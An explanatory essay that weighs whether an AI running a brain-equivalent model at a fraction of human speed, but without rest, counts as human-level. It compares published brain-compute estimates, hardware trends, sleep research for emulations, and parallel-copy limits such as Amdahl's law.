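# Whether a slower AI that never rests counts as equivalent to a human brain

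## What it means to run a brain-equivalent model at a given speed

Human-level artificial intelligence usually means a computer system that can do the cognitive work a human can do, but the phrase doesn't specify how long the system may take. A brain-equivalent model is software that can do the cognitive tasks a human brain can do, however it works inside. Suppose the model needs 10^15 arithmetic operations per second to keep pace with a person, but the only available computer performs 10^14. The model still runs, but at one-tenth of the person's speed, so a problem that takes the person one hour takes the machine ten.

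Some people consider a machine that runs a brain-equivalent model at a tenth of human speed already roughly human-level, because it never sleeps and a factor of ten is small compared with the rate at which computers improve. Others object that a faster mind is worth more than extra copies of a slow one, or that speed is part of intelligence. They all start from the same arithmetic, but their disagreement affects what "human-level AI" means and when to expect it.

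### The speed relation

Compute is the amount of calculation a machine can do. The usual measure of the compute available at a given moment is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the machine performs per second. A model runs in real time when one second of its thinking takes one second on the clock. Its speed is then a ratio:

speed = compute available ÷ compute needed for real time

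In the opening case, this ratio is 10^14 ÷ 10^15, or 0.1. On a machine with 10^16 FLOP/s, the ratio for the same model is 10, so it does ten hours of thinking in one hour.

The ratio is meaningful only if the software exists. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) mainly concludes that the compute is enough given the right software, which may be very hard to create. Creating a model also takes far more compute than running it. One of his examples is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. A machine could therefore be fast enough to run a brain-equivalent model even if nobody is able to create one.

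Memory must also be adequate, because a processor does no work while it waits for data. The work must also be divided among the chips, since a machine's 10^14 FLOP/s may be the sum of many processors, and the full sum counts only when the model keeps all of them busy at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, expected brain simulations to divide up easily because the brain itself is highly parallel. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, is less certain, because graphics processors reach their high FLOP/s figures by applying the same operation to many pieces of data at once, and it is hard to say how much that restriction reduces their usefulness. Carlsmith assumes these problems away and warns that his figures therefore do not show which actual computers could do the job.

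### Counting synapses and scaling up the retina

Forecasters cannot time a program that does not exist yet, so they have based their estimates on the brain, either counting the events inside it or scaling up from a small part whose function engineers can already reproduce.

Bostrom counted events. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5 × 10^3 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. He supposed that signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second and that each signal carries about 5 bits:

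10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He gives the result as 10^17 operations a second, counting one bit as one operation. He thinks this is close to an upper limit and that the true value might be much lower. A signal often rises above the brain's noise only when large pools of neurons fire together, and a program would not have to reproduce that duplication.

The figure of 100 signals a second is the weakest factor in Bostrom's product. Carlsmith puts the average between 0.1 and 1, mainly because of energy limits. By one estimate he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes (electrical pulses) per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's product falls to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

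The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres lead out of the retina, each carrying a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. That is 1,000 instructions a second for each of its 10^11 neurons, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce the combined behaviour of groups of about a thousand neurons.

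Both the retina estimate and the multiplier in this calculation are uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's own shorter account of his study, points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For instance, it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. The multiplier ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which turns Moravec's billion into 10^12 to 10^15. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he once scaled by neuron count and got 10^13. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells give higher estimates. They seem to use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain, though Carlsmith is very unsure of those numbers and suspects that such networks do more arithmetic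 than the task requires.

### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and put most weight on a refined version of the synapse count. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals a second. In the simplest model, each arrival takes one operation, in which the computer adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. He allows 1 to 100 operations per arrival to cover complications such as the way a spike's effect rises and fades, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He separately estimates that modeling how a neuron fires or stays silent takes 10^2 to 10^6 FLOP/s, which gives the same range for 10^11 neurons. Learning is harder to estimate, and he counts it as a significant source of doubt.

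Within that range, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He gives less than a ten per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed, partly because erasing information takes energy, and an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations a second. He does not treat that figure as a strict limit, since the brain need not work by anything like ordinary operations.

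All of these figures are for how much computing power would be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a builder who wants to know how many bricks a bridge takes and has one old bridge to study. If the old bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is certainly enough, but doesn't show how few a better design could use. If the old bridge is steel, no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it. Similarly, no single number of FLOP/s is equivalent to a brain, because brains do not do floating-point arithmetic.

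Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how quickly a computer passes messages around a large network, rather than how quickly it does arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge, multiplies 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1–2 spikes a second, and gets 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer in the November 2014 rankings reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range. Large supercomputers have tended to deliver 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and at that ratio the brain's range would equal about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The measure is a less independent check than AI Impacts suggests, because the synapse count and firing rate it uses are the same two uncertain quantities that drive Carlsmith's estimate.

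### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not narrowed the range of estimates. Shiller adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (May 2026) uses 10^16, with an order of magnitude of doubt on either side, as a reference unit and does not claim that this much compute would reproduce a mind. It says that the literature spans 10^15 to 10^17, which understates the spread. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) arrives at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18, and at 6.24 × 10^18 by a second route. The first range assumes that neurons fire at the fastest rate their recovery time permits, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, whereas Carlsmith uses an average of one or fewer. That choice alone raises the estimate by three orders of magnitude or more.

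The highest estimates of the computing power a brain-equivalent model needs are for whole brain emulation, which copies the structure of a particular brain into software. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call its hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. The range is wide because it is unclear how much biological detail the copy must include. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the roadmap's estimates for three levels of detail: 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for detailed electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for the chemistry of metabolism. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as reproducing the brain's inner causes as well as its outputs. Brain-equivalent models in general have to match only what the brain can do,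 so the top of this range is a poor guide to the computing power they need.

At the low end, Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough. He trims Carlsmith's spike count to 10^13–10^14 and allows one operation per spike. He would then cut the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, because running the brain's methods directly should take less computation than simulating the neurons that run them. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. The principle is sound, but the size of the cut is a guess, as Byrnes acknowledges. When he wrote, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 for much the same quantity.

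Byrnes also separates an AI's level from its speed in his forecast. He gives an 85 per cent probability that a high-end gaming computer on sale in 2033 will be able to run human-level AI at 20 per cent of human speed or faster.

The table applies the speed relation to one machine with 10^15 FLOP/s, taking each author's "operation" or "instruction" as one FLOP.

| Estimate | FLOP/s for real time | Speed on the machine | Clock time for one hour of thinking |
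|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 10 times real time | 6 minutes |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | real time | 1 hour |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 1/10 | 10 hours |
| Bostrom | 10^17 | 1/100 | about 4 days |
| AI Impacts, spiking network | 10^18 | 1/1,000 | about 6 weeks |

### A tenfold gap inside a larger doubt

Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, and Carlsmith's range spans a factor of ten thousand. A calculation based on such an estimate, showing that a computer would run a brain-equivalent model at one-tenth speed, could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the computer might run the model in real time or at one-hundredth speed.

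The date of parity, when computers first supply what the brain-equivalent model needs, is vague for the same reason. Bostrom assumed that computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, so a tenfold gain would take about three to five years. He expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's estimate of 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and his own estimate of 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. Uncertainty about the brain therefore moved the date by eleven to sixteen years, while a tenfold shortfall in speed would have moved it by about a third of that. How long a tenfold gain takes now depends on what one measures. In Shiller's figures, the FLOP/s of graphics processors double about every two and a half years, so a tenfold gain takes about eight years. Nvidia's total capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months, so a tenfold gain in that capacity takes under three years. If Carlsmith's best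 guess of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, a single chip has already reached parity and only the software remained to be found. Shiller lists Nvidia's H100 at a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

It is reasonable not to argue over a year or two in the date of parity, but that doesn't mean a machine running at one-tenth speed is as good as one running in real time. Even if estimates are too uncertain to tell which speed a machine will reach, the slower one would take ten times as long to do the same work.

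Once the program exists, its speed is also no longer in doubt. The denominator in the speed relation is the compute that a particular program needs, and a better-written version of the same model may need a tenth as much. Anyone with a working version can measure its speed by timing it. If it takes ten hours to solve a problem that takes a person one hour, it is ten times slower than a person, whatever the right compute figure for the brain turns out to be. Calling that machine equivalent to a brain requires a further argument about how much speed matters.

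### Serial speed, parallel copies and throughput

Serial speed is how fast one running copy of the model completes steps that must be done in order. Suppose a proof has a hundred steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes a person a minute. The person finishes in an hour and forty minutes, while a copy running at one-tenth of human speed takes nearly seventeen hours.

Parallel copies are separate instances of the same model running at the same time. A machine with 10^16 FLOP/s can run ten real-time copies of a model that needs 10^15. Shiller uses the same division to ask how many digital minds the world's chips could support. If the chips totaled 10^24 FLOP/s and each mind needed 10^13, they could run 10^11 minds at once.

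Throughput is the total work done per unit of time by all copies together. With one real-time copy as the unit,

throughput = number of copies × speed of each = total compute ÷ compute needed for real time

so a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s has the same throughput whether it runs one copy of the model in real time or ten copies at one-tenth speed. Hand it ten reports to read, each an hour's work for a person, and either arrangement finishes the pile after ten hours. The single fast copy has the first report ready after one hour, though, while the ten slow copies have nothing ready until the end. Hand it only one report, and nine of the slow copies sit idle while the tenth spends ten hours on it.

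## The case that a slow machine that never stops is roughly equivalent

The case for calling a slow machine roughly equivalent to a human brain depends on counting work by the month. A copy that takes ten hours to read a report may still suit an employer who wants as many reports as possible read by the end of the month, because it also reads through nights, weekends and holidays. It is no use to an employer who needs one report by lunchtime.

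No single author seems to have set out the whole case, but writers on brain emulation, economics and forecasting have each supplied parts of it. Put together, it goes like this:

1. What matters is how much work a mind completes over weeks or months, not how soon any one piece is ready.
2. A machine can work all 168 hours of the week, whereas a full-time employee works about 40.
3. If one copy of the model does too little, its owner can run more copies.
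4. If the hardware still falls short by a factor of up to ten, ordinary progress will close the gap within a few years.
5. So a computer that comes within a factor of ten of what a brain-equivalent model needs for real time is already roughly human-level.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) comes closest to the premise about completed work. He imagines an economy run by whole brain emulations, which he calls ems. He considers it a myth that the economy would grow much faster because ems can think faster than people. He argues that growth speeds up mainly because factories can make new workers as quickly as they make machines. His typical em runs a thousand times faster than a person, so his argument does not by itself show that slowness does little harm.

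The premises about hours and copies both appear in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with a researcher on the long-run effects of AI. Shulman points out that an AI model doesn't sleep, take time off, or spend years in education and retirement. It can work 8,760 hours a year, and at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed, its labour would be worth $876,000. He then multiplies by the number of copies, estimating that if computers were as energy-efficient as the brain, which uses 20 watts, 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 50,000 brain-equivalents for every living person. He thinks it fair to multiply because a country with twice the workforce tends to produce at least twice as much, once it has had time to build the extra tools and buildings. However, his machines do an hour of human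 work in an hour, and he isn't defending slower ones.

Bostrom gives the premise about hardware progress in a footnote to his 1998 paper, where he treats a tenfold error in his estimate of the brain's computing power as changing when hardware will match it by only a few years.

### What the extra hours are worth

A machine that never stops delivers a weekly amount of human-speed thinking that depends only on its speed:

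hours delivered per week = 168 × speed

where speed is a fraction of human speed. The machine matches a full-time employee when the result is 40, which happens at 40 ÷ 168, or 24 per cent of human speed. At 20 per cent it delivers 33.6 hours, a little over four days' work. At 10 per cent it delivers 16.8 hours, about two days' work, so it takes 40 ÷ 16.8, or 2.4 copies, to match one employee. Even that assumes the copies' work adds up perfectly, which is generous for any job that doesn't split cleanly.

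Constant running therefore makes up for a factor of 4.2, so a machine that is ten times too slow still falls short by a factor of 2.4. Sleep accounts for a factor of only 1.5, since a person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 of the week's 168 hours. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from evenings and weekends, when the person is awake but not at work.

Extra copies don't make up for a single computer being ten times too slow, because that computer can run only one copy at a tenth of human speed. Running 2.4 copies takes 2.4 such computers, which together have 24 per cent of the computing power needed to run in real time. A single machine needs the same share to match a full-time employee by itself. On compute alone, then, premises about hours and copies support calling a machine equivalent to a full-time employee if its power is within a factor of about four of the real-time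 requirement, not ten.

Slow copies also need more memory for the same work. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that an emulation running at half speed needs about half the computing power but still has to store the whole brain. Ten copies running at one-tenth speed would therefore need about ten times the memory of one copy running in real time.

Using a 40-hour week also favours the machine most, because it counts all of the machine's running time but only a person's paid hours. Many people go on thinking about a hard problem after they leave the office. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt, 2025), a thought experiment about AI companies whose research staff are AIs, allows a factor of 3 for working around the clock. Greenblatt doesn't explain this figure, but it would fit a person who works 56 hours a week, which is plausible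 for a researcher at an AI company. The AIs in his scenario work 50 times as fast as humans, which includes the factor of 3. The remaining factor of about 17 has to come from other advantages, including faster thinking and better coordination.

The table gives the same sum for several human schedules.

| Human schedule | Hours a week | Machine's advantage from never stopping | Break-even speed | Copies needed at 10% speed |
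|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time job | 40 | 4.2 | 24% | 2.4 |
| Implied by Greenblatt's factor of 3 | 56 | 3.0 | 33% | 3.3 |
| Twelve hours every day | 84 | 2.0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| All waking hours | 112 | 1.5 | 67% | 6.7 |

None of these schedules gives the machine a tenfold advantage in hours. Shulman's mention of education and retirement suggests a comparison over a whole life. Someone who lives to 80 and works 2,000 hours a year for 45 years puts in 90,000 hours, and 80 years contain about 700,000, so the ratio is 7.8, still less than ten. That ratio is relevant to a society choosing between raising people and building machines, but less so to an employer, who hires adults and doesn't pay for their childhoods.

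### Byrnes's 20 per cent

Byrnes comes closest to a published forecast about a slow human-level machine, giving an 85 per cent chance that a 2033 gaming computer could run human-level AI at 20 per cent of human speed or faster. At exactly 20 per cent, a computer running nonstop would do the equivalent of 33.6 hours of human work a week, or 84 per cent of a 40-hour week. Byrnes sets a high bar for "human-level", the ability to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, so the computer would do most of the work of a full-time von Neumann.

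*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* doesn't explain why it uses 20 per cent. The figure is just below the 24 per cent at which a machine that never rests matches a full-time employee, but the post doesn't connect it with working hours.

Allowing for slowness also adds little to Byrnes's confidence. He gives a 75 per cent chance that a gaming computer from January 2023 would be enough for human-level AI at full human speed. His forecast for 2033 requires only a fifth of that speed and allows ten more years of chip improvement. If chip speed doubles every two and a half years, as in Shiller's figures, chips become 16 times faster in that time, so the later forecast has about 80 times as much slack. Yet his probability rises by only ten points, probably because his main doubts concern errors of a thousandfold or more. A machine that was a thousand times too slow would deliver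 only ten minutes of thought a week. He thinks the most likely such error is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with brute force.

### How long a factor of ten takes to close

Bostrom's footnote is about how finely a simulation must divide time. His estimate of 10^17 operations a second assumes that ten-millisecond steps are fine enough to follow the brain's signals. One-millisecond steps would take ten times as many operations, which he says would "merely add three to five years" to his latest date for brain-equivalent hardware. A tenfold gain takes about 3.3 doublings, or roughly three to five years at his doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

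He was asking when hardware would be ready to run a brain in real time, but his answer also supports the case for slow machines. If today's machine runs the model at one-tenth speed, its successor in three to five years should run it in real time, so the slow machine is at worst a few years early. The wait to match a full-time employee is even shorter. A machine that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as the employee, so it needs only 2.4 times its current speed, which takes 1.25 doublings.

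Those calculations use Bostrom's doubling times from 1998. Shiller's figures for chip speed and supply give newer doubling times, and prices are another measure. AI Impacts estimated that brain-scale message-passing performance cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, and guessed that the price would fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years. Both ends of that forecast imply that the price falls tenfold about every 4.2 years.

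Software also improves, so the same chip can do more. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who cites an OpenAI estimate that algorithms for training image classifiers had become 44 times as efficient in seven years, which is a doubling about every 15 months. Algorithms for a brain-equivalent model might improve faster or slower.

| Trend | Doubling (or halving) time | Years to close a factor of 10 | Years to close the 2.4 left after working hours |
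|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, fast case | 12 months | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Bostrom, slow case | 18 months | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Speed of one graphics processor (Shiller) | 30 months | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| Nvidia's total chip capacity (Shiller) | 10 months | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Price of message-passing performance (AI Impacts) | 15 months | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms (OpenAI's estimate) | 15 months | 4.3 | 1.6 |

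Gains in chips and software multiply. If a single processor gets ten times faster in 8.3 years and the program gets ten times more efficient in 4.3, the two together give a tenfold gain in about 2.8 years. Bostrom's "three to five years" has therefore held up fairly well, although individual chips now improve more slowly than he assumed and most of the gain has to come from better programs.

The trends in the table have different effects. A faster chip or a more efficient program speeds up each copy. Growth in total chip capacity, or a fall in price, mainly lets an owner run more copies, and adding a thousand copies at one-tenth speed doesn't make any of them faster. Anyone who relies on these last two trends to close the gap has already accepted that only total output matters.

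At the end of 2009, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, predicted in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 (Legg, 2009). He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be what held back human-level AI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. The first machine to pass 10^18 FLOPS on the standard ranking did so in 2022, only two years later than he predicted. Hardware trends of this kind are regular enough to support the claim that a tenfold shortfall closes in a few years, but uncertainty about the brain means the shortfall may not be tenfold.

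An owner can also close the gap at once by buying more hardware, if the model will run across several machines. For a model that needs only a few processors, even a tenfold shortfall just means a larger bill, but the owner of a model that already fills the largest computer in existence has to wait for better hardware. In 1998 buying more was hardly an option at the frontier. Bostrom mentions a $94 million US government order for a supercomputer twice as powerful as the fastest then running, and observes that even huge extra funding would bring only a modest gain in the short term. By 2023 Byrnes could point out that eight linked high-end graphics processors rented for less than $10 an hour. He argued that minds like von Neumann's at that price would transform the world, even if he had underestimated the requirement tenfold and hardware never improved again.

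### Whether an emulated brain would need sleep

This arithmetic assumes that the machine can work all 168 hours of the week. That is reasonable for ordinary software, setting aside breakdowns and errors that may build up over a long run. It is less obvious for a whole brain emulation, because a faithful copy of a brain may need sleep too.

Suppose an emulation runs at one-tenth of human speed and sleeps for eight of every 24 subjective hours. Each of its days lasts ten calendar days. It is awake for six days and 16 hours, then asleep and unable to work for three days and eight hours. On average, it has 11.2 subjective waking hours a week. Even if it works through all of them, it takes 3.6 copies to match a full-time employee, compared with 2.4 if it never slept.

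Biologists have not settled what sleep is for. *The mitochondrial theory of sleep* lists several proposed functions, including reorganizing the brain's networks, consolidating memories, strengthening the immune system, removing toxins and balancing the body's energy. An emulation has no infections to fight and no toxins to remove, so it might not need sleep if those are the reasons for it. It might still need sleep if the reason is to consolidate memories, because a model that can do what a brain does has to be able to learn.

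Some recent evidence suggests that the need for sleep has a bodily cause. In *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025) compared gene activity in single brain cells from rested and sleep-deprived flies. In a set of neurons that control sleep, the genes that became more active after sleep loss coded almost entirely for proteins involved in producing energy. These neurons' mitochondria, which supply the cells with energy, had also fragmented, and the damage reversed after the flies caught up on sleep.

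If the need for sleep comes from how cells produce energy, an emulation that reproduces only spikes and synapses leaves out the cause. An emulation detailed enough to include metabolism would include the cause, but by the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap it would need about ten million times as much computing power. The simpler emulation might still sleep, because it would contain copies of the neurons that control sleep. Its designers would have to work out what those neurons should do without the chemical signals that normally drive them.

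A rival account ties sleep to learning. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli propose, in their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, that a day's experience strengthens the brain's synapses on balance and that sleep weakens them again. Their 2012 paper *Time to Be SHY?* calls sleep "the price we pay for plasticity". *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* cites as evidence microscope work which found that about 80 per cent of synapses in the cortex shrink during sleep.

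On this hypothesis, an emulation would avoid some of the brain's reasons for sleeping, but not all. *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)*, a modelling study, distinguishes the burden that stronger synapses place on a single neuron from the benefits that weakening them brings to the whole brain. Stronger synapses need more energy, space and cellular supplies, but a computer can store a strong synapse in the same number of bits as a weak one. If the weakening is selective, so that the most important synapses keep their strength, the study proposes that it also consolidates memories, extracts the gist of what happened, integrates new memories with old ones and restores the ability to learn. An emulation that skipped this process might run well for a day or two and then gradually lose its ability to learn anything new.

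Its operators might hope to do the weakening in the background while the emulation keeps working. *The Sleeping Brain* (2023), an essay defending the hypothesis, gives a reason to doubt this is possible. A sleeping animal can't watch for predators. If a brain could do the same job while awake, natural selection would probably have found a way, so whatever sleep does must require the brain to be cut off from its senses. This inference is persuasive for animals, which have only one brain each, but operators could copy an emulation and let the copy sleep while the original works. The difficulty would be combining the copy's rested synapses with whatever the original had learned in the meantime.

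Frank (2012) reviewed the evidence in *Erasing Synapses in Sleep* and called the hypothesis elegant, but concluded that its mechanisms were mysterious and its functional significance unknown. *Memory consolidation during sleep* notes that little direct evidence yet links the memories a brain consolidates overnight to how well it learns the next day. Sleep may help with both through separate processes.

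Computer simulations let researchers study learning without the biology. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Artificial brains may need sleep too* (2020) reports that spiking neural networks, programs that learn in much the way living brains do, became unstable when they learned without interruption. Periods that resembled sleep steadied them. These networks have no mitochondria and no toxins, so the instability must come from the learning. The laboratory concludes that intelligent machines will "almost certainly" need rest, but that goes well beyond results from one family of networks. Most current AI models avoid the problem because their parameters are fixed after training, though this also means they don't learn from their work as an employee does.

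An emulation that keeps learning probably needs some equivalent of sleep, but not necessarily eight hours of it. Evolution had to fit every function of sleep into one nightly shutdown, but engineers could drop the functions that serve only the body.

### Restarting from a rested copy

Hanson's ems avoid tiredness by making short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, at the start of a working day and ending or retiring them when it is over. Every spur begins as fresh as the em it came from, and none has to be kept running through an evening or a night. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three. The size of the saving makes sense, since he expects ordinary ems to work perhaps 12 hours in each of their own days, and running them for the other 12 also costs money. He also expects storage to be cheap enough for an em to save its state at least every five minutes of its own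 time, so there would be plenty of rested versions to copy.

An ordinary em on that schedule would work only half the time. At one-tenth of human speed, it would do the equivalent of 8.4 hours of human work a week, and it would need to run at 48 per cent of human speed to match a full-time employee. A steady supply of spurs would bring the figures back to 16.8 hours and 24 per cent.

What a spur learns is lost when it ends. This matters little for tasks that fit inside a day, and Hanson thinks many spur tasks would take an hour of the em's time, which is ten hours on the clock at one-tenth speed. On a project that lasts for months, though, each new spur would have to start by reading its predecessors' notes. Suppose a spur stays fresh for 16 hours of its own time. An em that sleeps normally spends two-thirds of its running time awake, so spurs get more done only if each needs less than about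 five and a third hours to catch up. A spur could probably catch up that quickly from notes on a legal case or a piece of software, but notes are a poor way to pass on a skill that takes practice, such as a feel for which experiments are worth trying.

A compromise is to let one em learn, sleep and improve in the ordinary way, and make the working copies from it. Hanson expects training to become cheap because many copies share the cost of preparing one em. With thousands of copies, the original's sleep adds almost nothing to the cost of each. The owner of one slow machine doesn't get this saving, because no copy can work while the machine is running the original.

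### Hours spent waiting for people

A machine that never needs rest can still be idle for much of the week, because someone has to give it work and answer its questions. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, give some idea of how much of the week such a machine would spend working.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long agents run inside the company's research organization. By mid-August 2026, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 hours per human workday, or 124 hours over a five-day week. A single agent that never stopped would run for 168 hours a week. OpenAI's researchers have about as much access to agents as anyone in the world and often ran several at once, yet they used less agent time per person than that one agent could supply. Until June, the agents had run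 for fewer hours than the humans worked.

Those hours measure running time, not results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading the 3.1 as three additional researchers. Cost may explain some of the idle time, as the median researcher was already using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over the previous six months, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that gets stuck at seven in the evening may have to wait until the next morning for help.

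People can get more hours of work from agents by running several at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that by June 2026 the heaviest 1 per cent of daily users at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of two and a half agents running around the clock. When one agent has to wait, the others can carry on, but the person running them all has more questions to answer.

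Waiting for people reduces a slow machine's output proportionally less than a fast one's. Suppose a model needs an answer from a person after every eight hours of thinking, and each answer takes 16 hours to arrive. A model running in real time then works for eight hours out of every 24, so it delivers 56 hours of thinking a week instead of 168. A model running at one-tenth of that speed takes 80 hours to do eight hours of thinking, and a 16-hour wait adds only a fifth to that. It delivers 14 hours of thinking a week instead of 16.8, which is a quarter of the fast model's output rather than a tenth.

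This is probably the best support for the view that a tenfold difference in speed matters less than it seems, and it applies wherever people set the pace. It also depends on those people being willing to wait, since the slow machine would send them a question only once every four days.

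## The case that thinking faster is worth more than adding copies

Counting 2.4 copies at one-tenth speed as one full-time employee assumes that the copies' work adds up. That holds if each copy has its own pile of reports to read. On a shared project, some steps have to wait for others, and the copies repeat each other's work or spend time keeping each other informed. People who think speed matters more than the number of copies therefore argue that ten slow copies achieve less than one fast copy, even though both use the same amount of compute.

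### Amdahl's law

The argument began with computers in 1967, when Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, defended fast single processors against plans to link many slower ones. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions computers executed were data-management housekeeping, which apparently had to happen in sequence. He thought a specialized system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Even with unlimited processors for the rest of the work, a program could then run only five to seven times faster. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing "is wasted" unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

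His paper contains no equations, but engineers have since turned the argument into a formula. If f is the share of a job whose steps must follow one another, and N workers split the rest evenly, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ N)

Suppose one person needs 100 hours to do a job, with 10 hours for steps that must happen in order and 90 for work that can be split. Ten people need 10 hours for the ordered steps and 9 for the rest, so they finish in 19 hours, 5.3 times as fast as one person. A thousand people need just over 10 hours. No team can finish in less than 10 hours, so adding people can never make the job more than 10 times as fast. In general, the limit is 1 ÷ f, where f is the fraction of the work that must happen in order.

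If copies running at one-tenth of human speed do the same job, the ordered steps take 100 hours instead of 10, and ten slow copies need another 90 hours for the rest. They finish after 190 hours, while a single real-time copy using the same compute finishes after 100. Adding copies shortens only the second part, so even a million would need 100 hours for the ordered steps, and by then the real-time copy would have finished the whole job. At one-tenth speed, no number of copies can finish before one person if at least a tenth of the job must be done in order.

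Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gave the best-known reply. By Amdahl's formula, a program with a serial share of 1 per cent should run only 91 times faster on 1,024 processors. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three programs with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. They did this by giving the larger machine a larger problem. Gustafson pointed out that people who get a more powerful computer rarely use it to finish the old calculation sooner. They run a finer simulation in the same time, and the serial part stays about the same size while the rest grows.

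His point also strengthens the case for slow copies. If the part of the job that can be split grows from 90 hours to 900, the real-time copy takes 910 hours and the ten slow copies take 1,000, which is about 10 per cent longer. The slow team always finishes 90 hours later, but that delay matters less as the job grows. Amdahl's law is a serious problem for slow machines mainly when little of the job can be split and somebody is waiting for the result.

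### Duplication and coordination

Amdahl's formula favors teams in one respect, because it assumes that they divide the parallel part perfectly. *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's 1975 book about software projects, argues that man-months measure a project's cost but not its progress. People and months are interchangeable only if the workers can split the task and never need to talk to each other. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of fifty contains 1,225.

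*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends both ideas to teams of humans and AI agents. It treats the novel part of a job as the serial share in Amdahl's law and predicts that this part will remain after AI has taken over the routine work.

Researchers working in parallel may also duplicate each other's work, as Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many of the same goods, but two laboratories that write the same paper have produced hardly more than one would. Copies of a single AI model are particularly likely to duplicate work because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

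### What a tenfold slowdown costs

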